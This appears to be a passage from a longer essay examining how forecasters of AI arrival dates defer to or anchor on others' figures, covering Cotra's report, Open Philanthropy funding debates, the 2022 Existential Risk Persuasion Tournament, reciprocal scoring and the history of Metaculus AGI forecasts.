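At about the same time, Eli Lifland wrote in *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk* (2022) that he had become more confident that the risk was serious but had hesitated to combine fairly early dates with high levels of danger. In the discussion that followed, he explained that he had been reluctant to adopt views at least as worrying as those of Cotra, Karnofsky and their colleagues. He meant a probability above 50% that AGI or something similar would arrive within 30 years, and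 above 15% that it would cause an existential catastrophe this century. He had since become less reluctant, and gave about a 20% chance of such AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050 and a good deal of probability on much later dates.

Both numbers are close to Cotra's of 2020, which were 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Lifland had started with later dates and moved them earlier after thinking about a breakthrough on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems for AI. He might have followed the evidence and happened to arrive near Cotra's date, or he might have felt that a respected colleague's date was a natural place to stop. His word "adopting" suggests that he was at least partly deferring, by deciding whose view to accept.

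Lifland also checked whether his sources were independent of one another. A reader had argued that Yudkowsky's past overconfidence was no reason to doubt Open Philanthropy's milder forecasts. Lifland thought it was some reason, though a weak one, because he understood that Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had strongly influenced Open Philanthropy's views.

Deference is much easier to study when forecasters put numbers on it, as Epoch AI did. Each staff member estimated how likely a published model was to be essentially right in its assumptions and method, and how likely a given forecaster or group was to be well calibrated. Epoch turned these estimates into weights and averaged them across the team. A commenter on Clarke's survey noticed that Epoch gave less weight to Cotra than the survey's respondents did, and more to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety.

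When a weight is explicit, anyone can calculate its effect. Suppose a team gives Cotra's forecast 20% of the total weight. When she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, the team's combined probability would have risen by 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points. Someone who defers without setting an explicit weight can't do this calculation and may not know whether they are giving her forecast 20% or 60%.

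Some people responded to Cotra's report by building their own models. One LessWrong commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* spent a couple of days collecting data and building a simple model that matched past progress, and joked about now deferring to it. Someone replied that Cotra's model was the best publicly available one by many measures, but conceded that the commenter's matched the past better. A modeller can still be influenced by a date they already know, but this commenter at least had their own result to compare with it.

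### How a cascade forms

An information cascade begins when people who can see each other's conclusions, but not each other's evidence, find it rational to ignore their own evidence. Suppose ten people announce in turn whether they expect AGI before or after 2040. They all start out thinking the two answers are equally likely, and each does some private research that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

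The first two people find evidence for "after" and announce it. The third finds evidence for "before" but can infer what the first two found. Two pieces of evidence outweigh one of equal strength, leaving odds of 7 to 3 for "after", so the third person also announces "after". The fourth person realises that the third would have announced "after" whatever they had found. The third person's announcement therefore carries no information, and the fourth person is in the same position as the third. Everyone else also announces "after", even if all eight of them privately found evidence for "before".

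An outsider who takes the ten announcements as independent would multiply ten sets of 7-to-3 odds and become more than 99.9% sure. But the announcements reveal only two pieces of evidence:

(7/3)² = 5.4, or odds of 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%

A group that falls into such a cascade has about a one-in-six chance of being wrong, however many people join it. Each person in the example reasons well and defers by the right amount, without anchoring, but the group still ignores most of what its members know.

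Forecasters create a similar problem when they give a year without saying where they got it. Suppose your own evidence suggests 2030 and four acquaintances tell you 2050. If you consider all five figures equally reliable, you might average them and get 2046. But if three of the acquaintances took 2050 from the fourth, you have only two independent figures, which average 2040, and counting the same forecast four times made your estimate six years later.

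A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that many intelligent people they trusted believed it. The commenter traced the claim through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so deferring to him was a good decision, but the dozen repetitions added nothing to what he had said.

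Greenblatt tries not to contribute to cascades. In his reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. These numbers were close to what he believed before taking other forecasters' views into account. Deferring to those forecasters made his distribution slightly wider and his median later, though it also raised his probability of very early arrival. He leaves out most of this deference so that readers can combine his forecast with other people's without counting theirs twice. His published forecast therefore differs from the one he would use to make a decision, though he thought the difference was too small to matter much.

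### Open Philanthropy's grants

Most readers who defer to a forecast change only their own plans, but a funder's beliefs can determine which research gets done. In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement more widely, of having expected AI too late and underestimated its dangers. He thought these beliefs had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them over better ones. His main example was Cotra's median of thirty years, which he paired with a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that the two reports represented the views that would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

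Yudkowsky invited others to contradict him with evidence that, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people who expected AGI earlier had directed substantial sums or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He said that internal debate would not be enough, and neither would public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared those statements to an expert on a sinking ship telling passengers heading for the lifeboats that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within a week.

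A participant with non-public knowledge of Open Philanthropy replied that "~30 year median timelines" was a reasonable description of its beliefs around 2020, if one had to give an organisation beliefs at all, but denied that Open Philanthropy had set out to promote the figure. Open Philanthropy had also published other forecasts. One, based on very general statistical assumptions, gave a much later date, and Davidson's compute-based model gave an earlier one. Davidson's work appeared two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had helped build the model wrote that its basic argument had been in place by December 2021.

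The same participant doubted that the thirty-year median had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders usually prefer to prepare for early arrival even when they think it unlikely. For example, Cotra's 2020 forecast gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and an 85% chance of later or no arrival. If a grant would do ten times as much good with arrival by 2036, that case contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to the grant's expected value, and later or no arrival contributes 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. A funder with a median of 2050 would then have good reason to design most of its grants for the years before 2036.

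Another reply claimed that Open Philanthropy had done roughly this. Its author believed that most of the organisation's AI safety money had targeted earlier dates and higher risks than the ones Yudkowsky described, and that many of its staff had medians below thirty years. The best documentary evidence came from 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that AGI had a better than 10% chance of arriving before 2036. He said that without that belief, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's areas, but with a lower priority. He wrote this four years before Cotra posted her draft, so the 2050 median can't have been the original reason for the programme's size. This doesn't show how Open Philanthropy chose between individual grants in 2020 or 2021, for which the reply relied mostly on its author's impressions.

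Yudkowsky was not satisfied, since he thought a funder could also influence what researchers believe. If it says that AI is probably far off but offers money for papers in case it isn't, it may attract applicants who agree, and the others may learn to write what it wants to read. The first participant, however, had worked at a research centre with an Open Philanthropy grant, and remembered being frustrated when an Open Philanthropy employee refused to share a belief because they didn't want grantees to fit their work to it. The participant accepted that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but thought they did so because they respected its thinkers, much as many rationalists defer to Yudkowsky. They thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

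MIRI's funding is difficult to use as evidence for either side. A commenter said that, according to its report on one MIRI grant, Open Philanthropy had considered amounts from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chosen the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics regarded MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its credibility. A funder whose median forecast was 2030 could have made the same decision.

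One commenter made a separate complaint about funders in general that is closer to a claim of anchoring. The commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy and the average funder expected AGI to take two to three times as long as the median safety researcher did, and suspected that funders mistook Cotra's weighting of her six anchors for a justified default. Kokotajlo replied that some biases pushed safety researchers towards early dates, while others, such as the fear of sounding like a crackpot, pushed the rest of the world towards late ones. He guessed that the second kind was stronger, but preferred arguing about AI itself to arguing about whose bias was worse.

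### How far a reader should have moved

Whether these readers and funders were anchored depends on how much Cotra's report should have influenced them, and participants in the December 2025 discussion disagreed about that. The participant who accepted the thirty-year description of Open Philanthropy thought a person with only vague opinions could reasonably change them a lot after reading even a rough argument, if it had some connection to reality. The same participant thought it was a mistake to adopt the report's distribution outright or to stop looking for other arguments.

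Another participant disagreed in principle, without judging the report itself. They said people can construct weak arguments for almost any date, so hearing one for 2050 should barely affect your beliefs. On this view, a detailed model that is unlikely to be right deserves little weight, even if nobody has a better one.

How much of a reader's shift could be anchoring depends on how much weight the report deserved. Suppose a reader would have said 2080 before seeing the report and said 2060 afterwards, moving two-thirds of the way to Cotra's date of 2050. If the report deserved two-thirds of the weight, the reader deferred correctly. If it deserved a tenth, the reader should have moved only to 2077. The other 17 years could be anchoring, or the reader may have consciously judged that Cotra knew more than she did.

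The example starts from a late date because, as one commenter recalled, many people in the effective altruism movement had expected AI even later than Cotra did in 2020. The commenter also recalled that her report had argued against putting much probability after 2100. For people with such late forecasts, 2050 was early, so giving it too much weight would have moved their forecasts earlier and closer to what most forecasters in this field believe now.

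### Question years that forecasters reuse

Forecasters also reuse the years in earlier forecasters' questions. Karnofsky's 2016 statement was about 2036, then exactly 20 years away. In 2020 and 2022, Cotra gave probabilities for 2036. Karnofsky used the year again in his 2021 forecasts, and Lifland used it in 2022, when it was 14 years away.

Keeping the year fixed lets readers directly compare probabilities for the same claim, as they could when Cotra twice gave a probability for 2036.

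Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which offered prizes for essays on AI timelines and risk, asked for the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The Future Fund, another grantmaker, had already used both years in a prize competition in September 2022, and Carlsmith had used 2070 in his 2021 report on AI risk. Neither year came from Cotra's median. When the Future Fund chose 2043, that year was about twenty years away, as 2036 had been in 2016.

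The year named in a question could still anchor the people who answer it. Someone who considers whether AGI will arrive before or after 2043 and then gives a median goes through the same two steps as the subjects in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. Organisers could test for an effect by asking half the entrants about 2033 instead and comparing the two groups' medians.

Yudkowsky complained instead that all the contest's money had gone to essays arguing for later dates and lower risk, although Open Philanthropy's staff later changed their minds in the opposite direction. The winning essays did lean that way, but only one of the six was mainly about dates. It argued from interest rates that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within the next thirty years. The results are therefore better evidence about the judges' views on risk than about their attachment to a particular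 year. Judges anchored on 2050 should also have resisted arguments for later dates, as well as earlier ones.

### What Cotra's own revision could reveal

Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022 was a natural test of whether her readers were deferring to her or anchored on her earlier forecast. Readers who deferred to her should have moved to 2040 as well, even without reading her reasons, while those anchored on 2050 should have stayed near it or moved only part of the way. Clarke's respondents could name either Cotra or her report, and named Cotra far more often. Most of the deference they declared was therefore to someone who no longer forecast 2050, though the survey can't show how many of them knew that.

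Lifland's median followed Cotra's after a delay and reached 2038 by January 2024, probably in part because of her update. The reader who discovered that their inside view was largely borrowed remembered both of her dates, which is consistent with either deference or anchoring. To distinguish the two on a larger scale, a researcher would need the same readers' medians from before and after August 2022 and a record of who had heard about her update.

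On the available evidence, open deference explains most of the report's visible influence on its readers. Respondents named Cotra when Clarke asked whom they deferred to, Epoch published its weights, and Lifland discussed whose views to adopt. Unnoticed anchoring is most likely among the many respondents who named themselves, but the survey can't show how many of them would trace their dates to somebody else if they thought about it. Open Philanthropy's own view was close to the thirty-year median, but it had commissioned the report and employed its author, so the figure was not simply an outside number to its staff.

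## The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters discussed the report

Clarke's survey recorded whom readers trusted on AI timelines but not how they reasoned. A forecasting tournament in the same year collected written reasons, some of which discuss Cotra's report. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and related developments, including advanced AI. Eighty were superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier tournaments on short-range questions. The other 89 were experts on AI, other catastrophic risks or existential risk in general.

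Participants first made their forecasts alone, then joined online discussion groups, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each superforecaster group with a group of experts for a second debate, after which everyone forecast individually again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Each team wrote a rationale for each question, summarising its members' arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

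### How the teams used other people's dates

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, quoted rationales from nine teams and listed Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecasts among the arguments for early dates. All the quotations under that point come from team 341. Its members thought the forecasts of Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community were among the stronger arguments for an early date for advanced AI, because Cotra and Kurzweil had studied the subject for a long time and Metaculus had a good record. Without strong arguments to the contrary, the team wrote, "it may be wise to defer somewhat". This is open deference, since the team named its sources and gave its reasons.

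On another question, the same team quoted Karnofsky's probability of about 50% by 2060, his summary of the biological anchors as about 50% by 2055, a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2059, and a Metaculus date of 2042. It also noted that Cotra had recently moved her own date earlier. She did so in August, in the middle of the tournament, so anyone who followed her work closely knew both of her dates.

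Two other teams mentioned Cotra or her method without using her date. Team 343 objected that the biological anchors method assumes no major bottlenecks lie ahead. Team 338 discussed her forecast of spending on training runs. Team 341 used her report on both sides of a question about hardware prices, citing the experts she had quoted, who expected much slower improvement over the next century, and her list of technologies that might keep prices falling. In these passages the teams used the report for its arguments, which they could do without moving their forecasts towards 2050.

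Several teams warned against following well-known forecasters. Teams 336 and 337 pointed to Kurzweil's failed predictions, and team 340 thought AI experts had a record of extreme optimism. Members of team 342 argued against giving much weight to Yudkowsky, whom they considered overconfident. Even team 341 rejected one of the dates it had quoted. Metaculus gave 2043 for a harder version of the tournament's question, which implied an earlier date for the question itself. The team thought Metaculus users had underestimated how hard it would be to combine several abilities in one system.

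The teams also disagreed about how much weight to give recent progress. In team 341, a few people with medians less than ten years away were extrapolating from the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others recalled about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed. Hadshar summarised their complaint as one about anchoring too much on the recent past. Team 343 made the related point that progress that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, and that nobody can tell from the early part of the curve when it will level off.

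### The dates they gave

The organisers defined advanced AI as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. They also asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would, by certain years, affirm that AGI exists.

| Group | Median date of advanced AI | 90% interval | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | By 2100 |
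|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 | 46% | 87% |

The dates for advanced AI come from only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts, nine of whom were experts on AI. If the probabilities rise linearly between the last two columns, the probability of Bostrom's announcement reaches 50% in about 2077 for superforecasters and about 2056 for experts.

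The superforecasters' median of 2060 is ten years later than Cotra's original median and 20 years later than her revised one, which counts against strong anchoring on either. But it is almost the same as two other dates that team 341 had quoted, Karnofsky's 2060 and the survey's 2059. The survey's date was for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is much harder than passing the tournament's four tests. A forecaster who borrowed that date without allowing for the difference would have answered about 2060. This could explain some answers in team 341, but the median covers several teams, and there is no sign that the others relied on the same two dates.

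Superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together during the tournament. The standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts. If everybody had anchored on one famous date during the discussions, the spread should have narrowed in both groups. But the AI experts may have known Cotra's date beforehand, in which case their first forecasts already reflected any anchoring on it.

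The experts' figures are also very sensitive to individual answers, because only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question. If five people gave probabilities of 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55%, and the first then switched to 10%, the standard deviation would rise from 5.6 to 17.9 percentage points.

The range of the superforecasters' forecasts may have narrowed because they shared evidence or because they conformed. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even teams of superforecasters struggle to limit conformity. The two groups influenced each other much less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side's views. They thought this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence like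 ideal Bayesians, but less so if participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. In that case, participants may have been anchored on their own first answers.

### The survey after the tournament

Between November 2022 and February 2023 the organisers asked participants for further forecasts, this time without discussion or rewards for accuracy. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 13% to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that had transformed the world to a comparable degree. They gave 3.8% to transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous peak. The experts gave 25% to AGI and 16% to transformative AI.

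These answers are much further from Cotra's forecast than 2060 is. One possible explanation is partial adjustment. If superforecasters privately expected powerful AI long after 2070, 2060 might be a compromise between that belief and the earlier dates they had been discussing. But the survey also described more demanding events, which would produce lower probabilities even without anchoring.

One question appeared in both the tournament and the survey, and the answers to it support the second explanation. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100. In the later survey, they gave 3%. The forecast barely changed without the discussion and the rewards, although more people answered the second time. The change in the event being forecast therefore probably explains most of the gap between 2060 and the survey's results.

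The survey answers were inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave growth above 15% a higher probability by 2070 than by 2100, though the same event can't be more likely by the earlier date. About 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, a deadline only about two years later. Someone with a firm date in mind, whether their own or Cotra's, would have answered more consistently. Many superforecasters seem to have had no settled date, and people without one are more easily influenced by a number or by a question's wording.

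### Who had seen the report

Nobody assigned the report to some participants and withheld it from others. The quoted rationales show that at least three teams knew of it, but not how many members had read it. Forecasters who already expected AI early were also more likely to mention the report. The design paper said participants would compare their forecasts with those of prominent experts and prediction markets, and recommended "sensible compromises" between deference and scepticism where the gaps were large. A forecaster who followed that advice by moving partway toward an outside date would have been deferring deliberately.

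Because the tournament ran in stages, a researcher could measure how far each person moved from the forecast they made alone, then compare teams that discussed Cotra's report with teams that did not. This would be a better comparison than the final medians allow. The Forecasting Research Institute has made the raw data public, according to a reply under its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The test would still have weaknesses, since there were few teams and some participants probably knew Cotra's date before they began.

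### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Three of the tournament's questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model. They covered the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training image classifiers. Hadshar and the institute's staff converted the superforecasters' median answers into the form Cotra's spreadsheet uses. They left her distribution of computing requirements unchanged because no question covered it.

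| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

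Spending made the largest difference to the result. Hadshar calculated the doubling time of 8.4 years from the superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050. Over those 26 years, spending would double about three times, from $35 million to roughly $300 million. Cotra had expected about $100 billion by 2040, over 300 times as much and ten years sooner.

Some of the differences in the table arise because the superforecasters and Cotra estimated different things, not because they disagreed. The superforecasters forecast retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large companies get. She also counted expensive training runs that companies keep secret. The superforecasters' faster rate for algorithms covers only image classification up to 2030, and Cotra had slowed the published rates for narrow tasks of this kind. Slowing the superforecasters' rate in the same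 way, to a halving every 2.7 years, did not change the results much.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 20% probability that the necessary computation is affordable by 2050, compared with 46% with Cotra's inputs. The probability reaches 35% by 2070 and about 60% by 2100. Hadshar's two posts, published three days apart, give different medians for this calculation. The median is about 2080 in the general post on timelines and about 2090 in the post on the inputs.

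The later date fits the model's output better. Between 2070 and 2100 the probability has to rise by 25 percentage points, and it reaches 50% after 15 of them:

2070 + 30 × (50 − 35)/(60 − 35) = 2088

The same straight line gives a probability of only about 43% in 2080. Both posts report nearly identical probabilities for 2050 and 2100, so they don't seem to describe different runs of the model. The figure of 2080 is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier draft.

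Neither year is the superforecasters' own forecast. They gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance of arriving by 2070, under the survey's stricter definition, compared with 35% in the model. Hadshar thought they would be unlikely to accept the model's assumptions. The 2090 date combines their views on prices, spending and algorithms with a requirement that the analysts chose to keep from Cotra.

### Present costs as a starting point

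The teams came closer to describing anchoring in their rationales for the spending question than in anything they wrote about Cotra's date. Team 338 wrote that the lower estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". Forecasters with higher estimates followed Cotra and assumed that spending would grow quickly towards limits set by company budgets and past megaprojects. Both groups therefore worked from reference figures, either the cost of AI training in 2022 or the amount a company or country could afford.

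Starting from present costs is reasonable if the forecaster then adjusts far enough. Forecasters also had arguments for some of the low estimates. Technology companies were cutting costs, new research suggested that the supply of text would limit the size of language models, and better algorithms could make training cheaper. Cotra herself had become less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025 because technology shares had fallen. Someone persuaded by these points could have forecast $35 million without anchoring on the current cost.

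That forecast soon proved too low. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive training run to date had cost more than $35 million, but less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion. Hadshar found the superforecasters' error striking because they had made their forecast after Cotra's and for an earlier year. Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, but Cotra's figure was closer.

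Part of the mistake on hardware came from outdated figures. Team 337 found that five of its eight forecasters had used an old Wikipedia article mentioned in the question's description. Most of them forecast that computation would cost more in the future than it already did. Their mistake differs from the one in the wheel experiment because they believed the article's figures were current, while the experiment's subjects knew that their number was random. The forecasters might have corrected their forecasts at once if they had seen newer prices.

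### How reciprocal scoring could pull forecasts together

Because nobody could check in 2022 whether 2060 was right, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions, a method that rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommended a version in which forecasters belong to separate groups, and each earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explained why this might work in terms of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

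Forecasters can also coordinate on a bad answer. In an example from the 2021 paper, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by switching alone. Karger and colleagues rule out the low-effort answers by assuming that the others know at least one person will work hard, and that everybody who works hard will reach the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for AI timelines, because people who have worked on the question for years still disagree by decades.

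The paper also includes a model in which forecasters care both about the truth and about matching the average forecast. If r is the share of weight they give to matching, the best forecast is:

Forecast = (1 − r) × own best estimate + r × expected average of the others

In that model each forecaster has only private evidence, so the two terms are equal and the best strategy is to submit an honest estimate. A well-known public date changes the result. Suppose r is one half and everyone has seen the public date of 2050. A forecaster's own research suggests 2080, and they consider the two dates equally reliable, so their honest estimate is 2065. The others have the same reason to lean towards 2050. Under these assumptions, everyone's best strategy is to give 2050 two-thirds of the weight and their own research one-third. The forecaster expects the others' research to average 2065 and the others'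 forecasts to average 2055, and therefore submits 2060.

That forecast is five years closer to the public date than the forecaster's real belief. This would look like anchoring to an outsider, although the forecaster moved deliberately to earn a better score. If forecasters cared only about the prize, everyone in this example would submit 2050.

The effect may have been smaller in the tournament. The design paper proposed asking forecasters each long-range question twice, once for their own view and once for their prediction of the other team's view. Someone who gives the two answers separately has less reason to distort the first. Participants did predict one another's views, since the 2025 paper reports that those who were very worried about AI overestimated other forecasters' long-range estimates of the risk. The 14-year gap between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts also makes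 it unlikely that both groups were strongly pulled towards the same date, although each group could have settled on its own.

An experiment in the 2021 paper gives some support to reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and asked them about outcomes less than a month away, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, offered another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and told the third that its forecasts would not count. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole distribution, the reciprocal-scoring group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. These participants could look up recent prices and case counts. People forecasting the arrival of AGI have no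 comparable data, so a famous forecast could influence them more.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results. The MMLU benchmark consists of exam questions in many subjects, and the QuALITY benchmark consists of questions about long texts.

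| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. But the same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters kept guessing too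 low after seeing their first errors. Slow adjustment from an old view of AI progress would produce this result.

If these errors carry over to longer-range forecasts, the superforecasters' date of 2060 was too late. A date closer to Cotra's 2050 or 2040 would then have been more accurate, so anchoring too strongly on her dates can't have been the main cause of the error.

Base rates, or how often similar things happened in the past, are a more likely cause. Superforecasters could see that AI had fallen short of expectations for decades and that most technologies change gradually, and this is good evidence on many questions. In the tournament as a whole, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

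However, a general tendency to stay too close to current figures doesn't explain all the errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of about 30. Forecasts closer to the figures at the time would have been more accurate on these questions. If superforecasters anchored on base rates, they did so mainly for AI, where the rationales mention both the long history of failed predictions and the low cost of existing projects.

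The AI results don't establish that the experts' date of 2046 is better. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts on the relevant subjects were about equally accurate, and people's short-range accuracy barely correlated with their views on long-range risks. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts gave it 9%.

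## The AGI dates on Metaculus, 2020 to 2026

Team 341 in the tournament thought Metaculus's good track record was a reason to give it some weight. The history of its AGI dates shows how quickly the crowd abandoned its early forecasts. It tells us less about why, because the people forecasting kept changing.

### The weak question and the general question

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", opened on 18 January 2020, and a system must pass four tests to satisfy it:

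- hold a conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, a competition based on the Turing test
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which test language comprehension
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms

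A single system has to do all of this and be able to explain, for example, how it solved an SAT problem.

The harder question, about the "first general AI system", opened on 23 August 2020. According to a March 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass four tests. It must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it using text, images and audio, and it must be able to direct a robot to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on exam questions in many subjects and pass a programming test.

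The easier question on Metaculus was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly". *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Astral Codex Ten, still used the name "first AGI". By March 2023 the title had changed, but the question kept the same four tests, as a copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) confirms. Anyone who answered from the title alone in 2020 may have pictured something harder than the tests and given a later date.

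The background section in both copies of the text also cites a study in which half of AI researchers gave a 50% probability to "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, and a survey whose middle range ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The first 20 or so forecasters therefore read mid-century dates just before giving a median of about 2050. They could have anchored on those dates or treated them as the best evidence available. But the dates can't explain the later changes in the median, because the text still contained them in 2023, when the median had moved more than 20 years earlier.

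### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Metaculus calculates the community prediction from each person's latest forecast. It ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest and takes a median that gives newer ones more weight. The method is meant to respond to large changes of opinion without being sensitive to a few outliers.

If the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, had a weight of e^√n, then with 1,800 forecasters the newest 200 forecasts would hold about 92% of the total weight, and the newest 85 would hold about 65%. A small group of active forecasters could therefore move the date even if nobody else updated their forecasts.

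Old forecasts still carry some weight. Metaculus now withdraws a forecast automatically if its owner does not update or reaffirm it within a set period, which by default is 10% of the question's lifetime. The weak question is due to close on 1 January 2200, so its lifetime is about 180 years and the default period is about 18 years. A forecast from January 2020 would therefore stay in the calculation until 2038 by default.

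### The record

In March 2023, Chris_Leong alerted LessWrong readers to how early both dates had become (*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, 2023). The tables add that snapshot to the other dated records. The two middle columns give the median and the 25%–75% range.

**Weakly general AI**

| When recorded | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | | About 20 | The Decoder |
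| February 2021 | 2036 | 2029 to 2059 | | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| 2022 | October 2042 | | | The Decoder |
| March 2023 | 2025 | | | Chris_Leong |
| Later in 2023 | January 2026 | | 747 | The Decoder |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1,663 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1,674 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | | About 1,700 | Metaculus |
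| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | | About 1,700 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | | About 1,800 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | About 1,800 | Metaculus |

**First general AI system**

| When recorded | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | | | The Decoder |
| March 2023 | About 2033 | | | Chris_Leong |
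| Later in 2023 | October 2031 | | | The Decoder |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 1,741 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | | | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | About 1,800 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | | About 1,900 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 | Metaculus |

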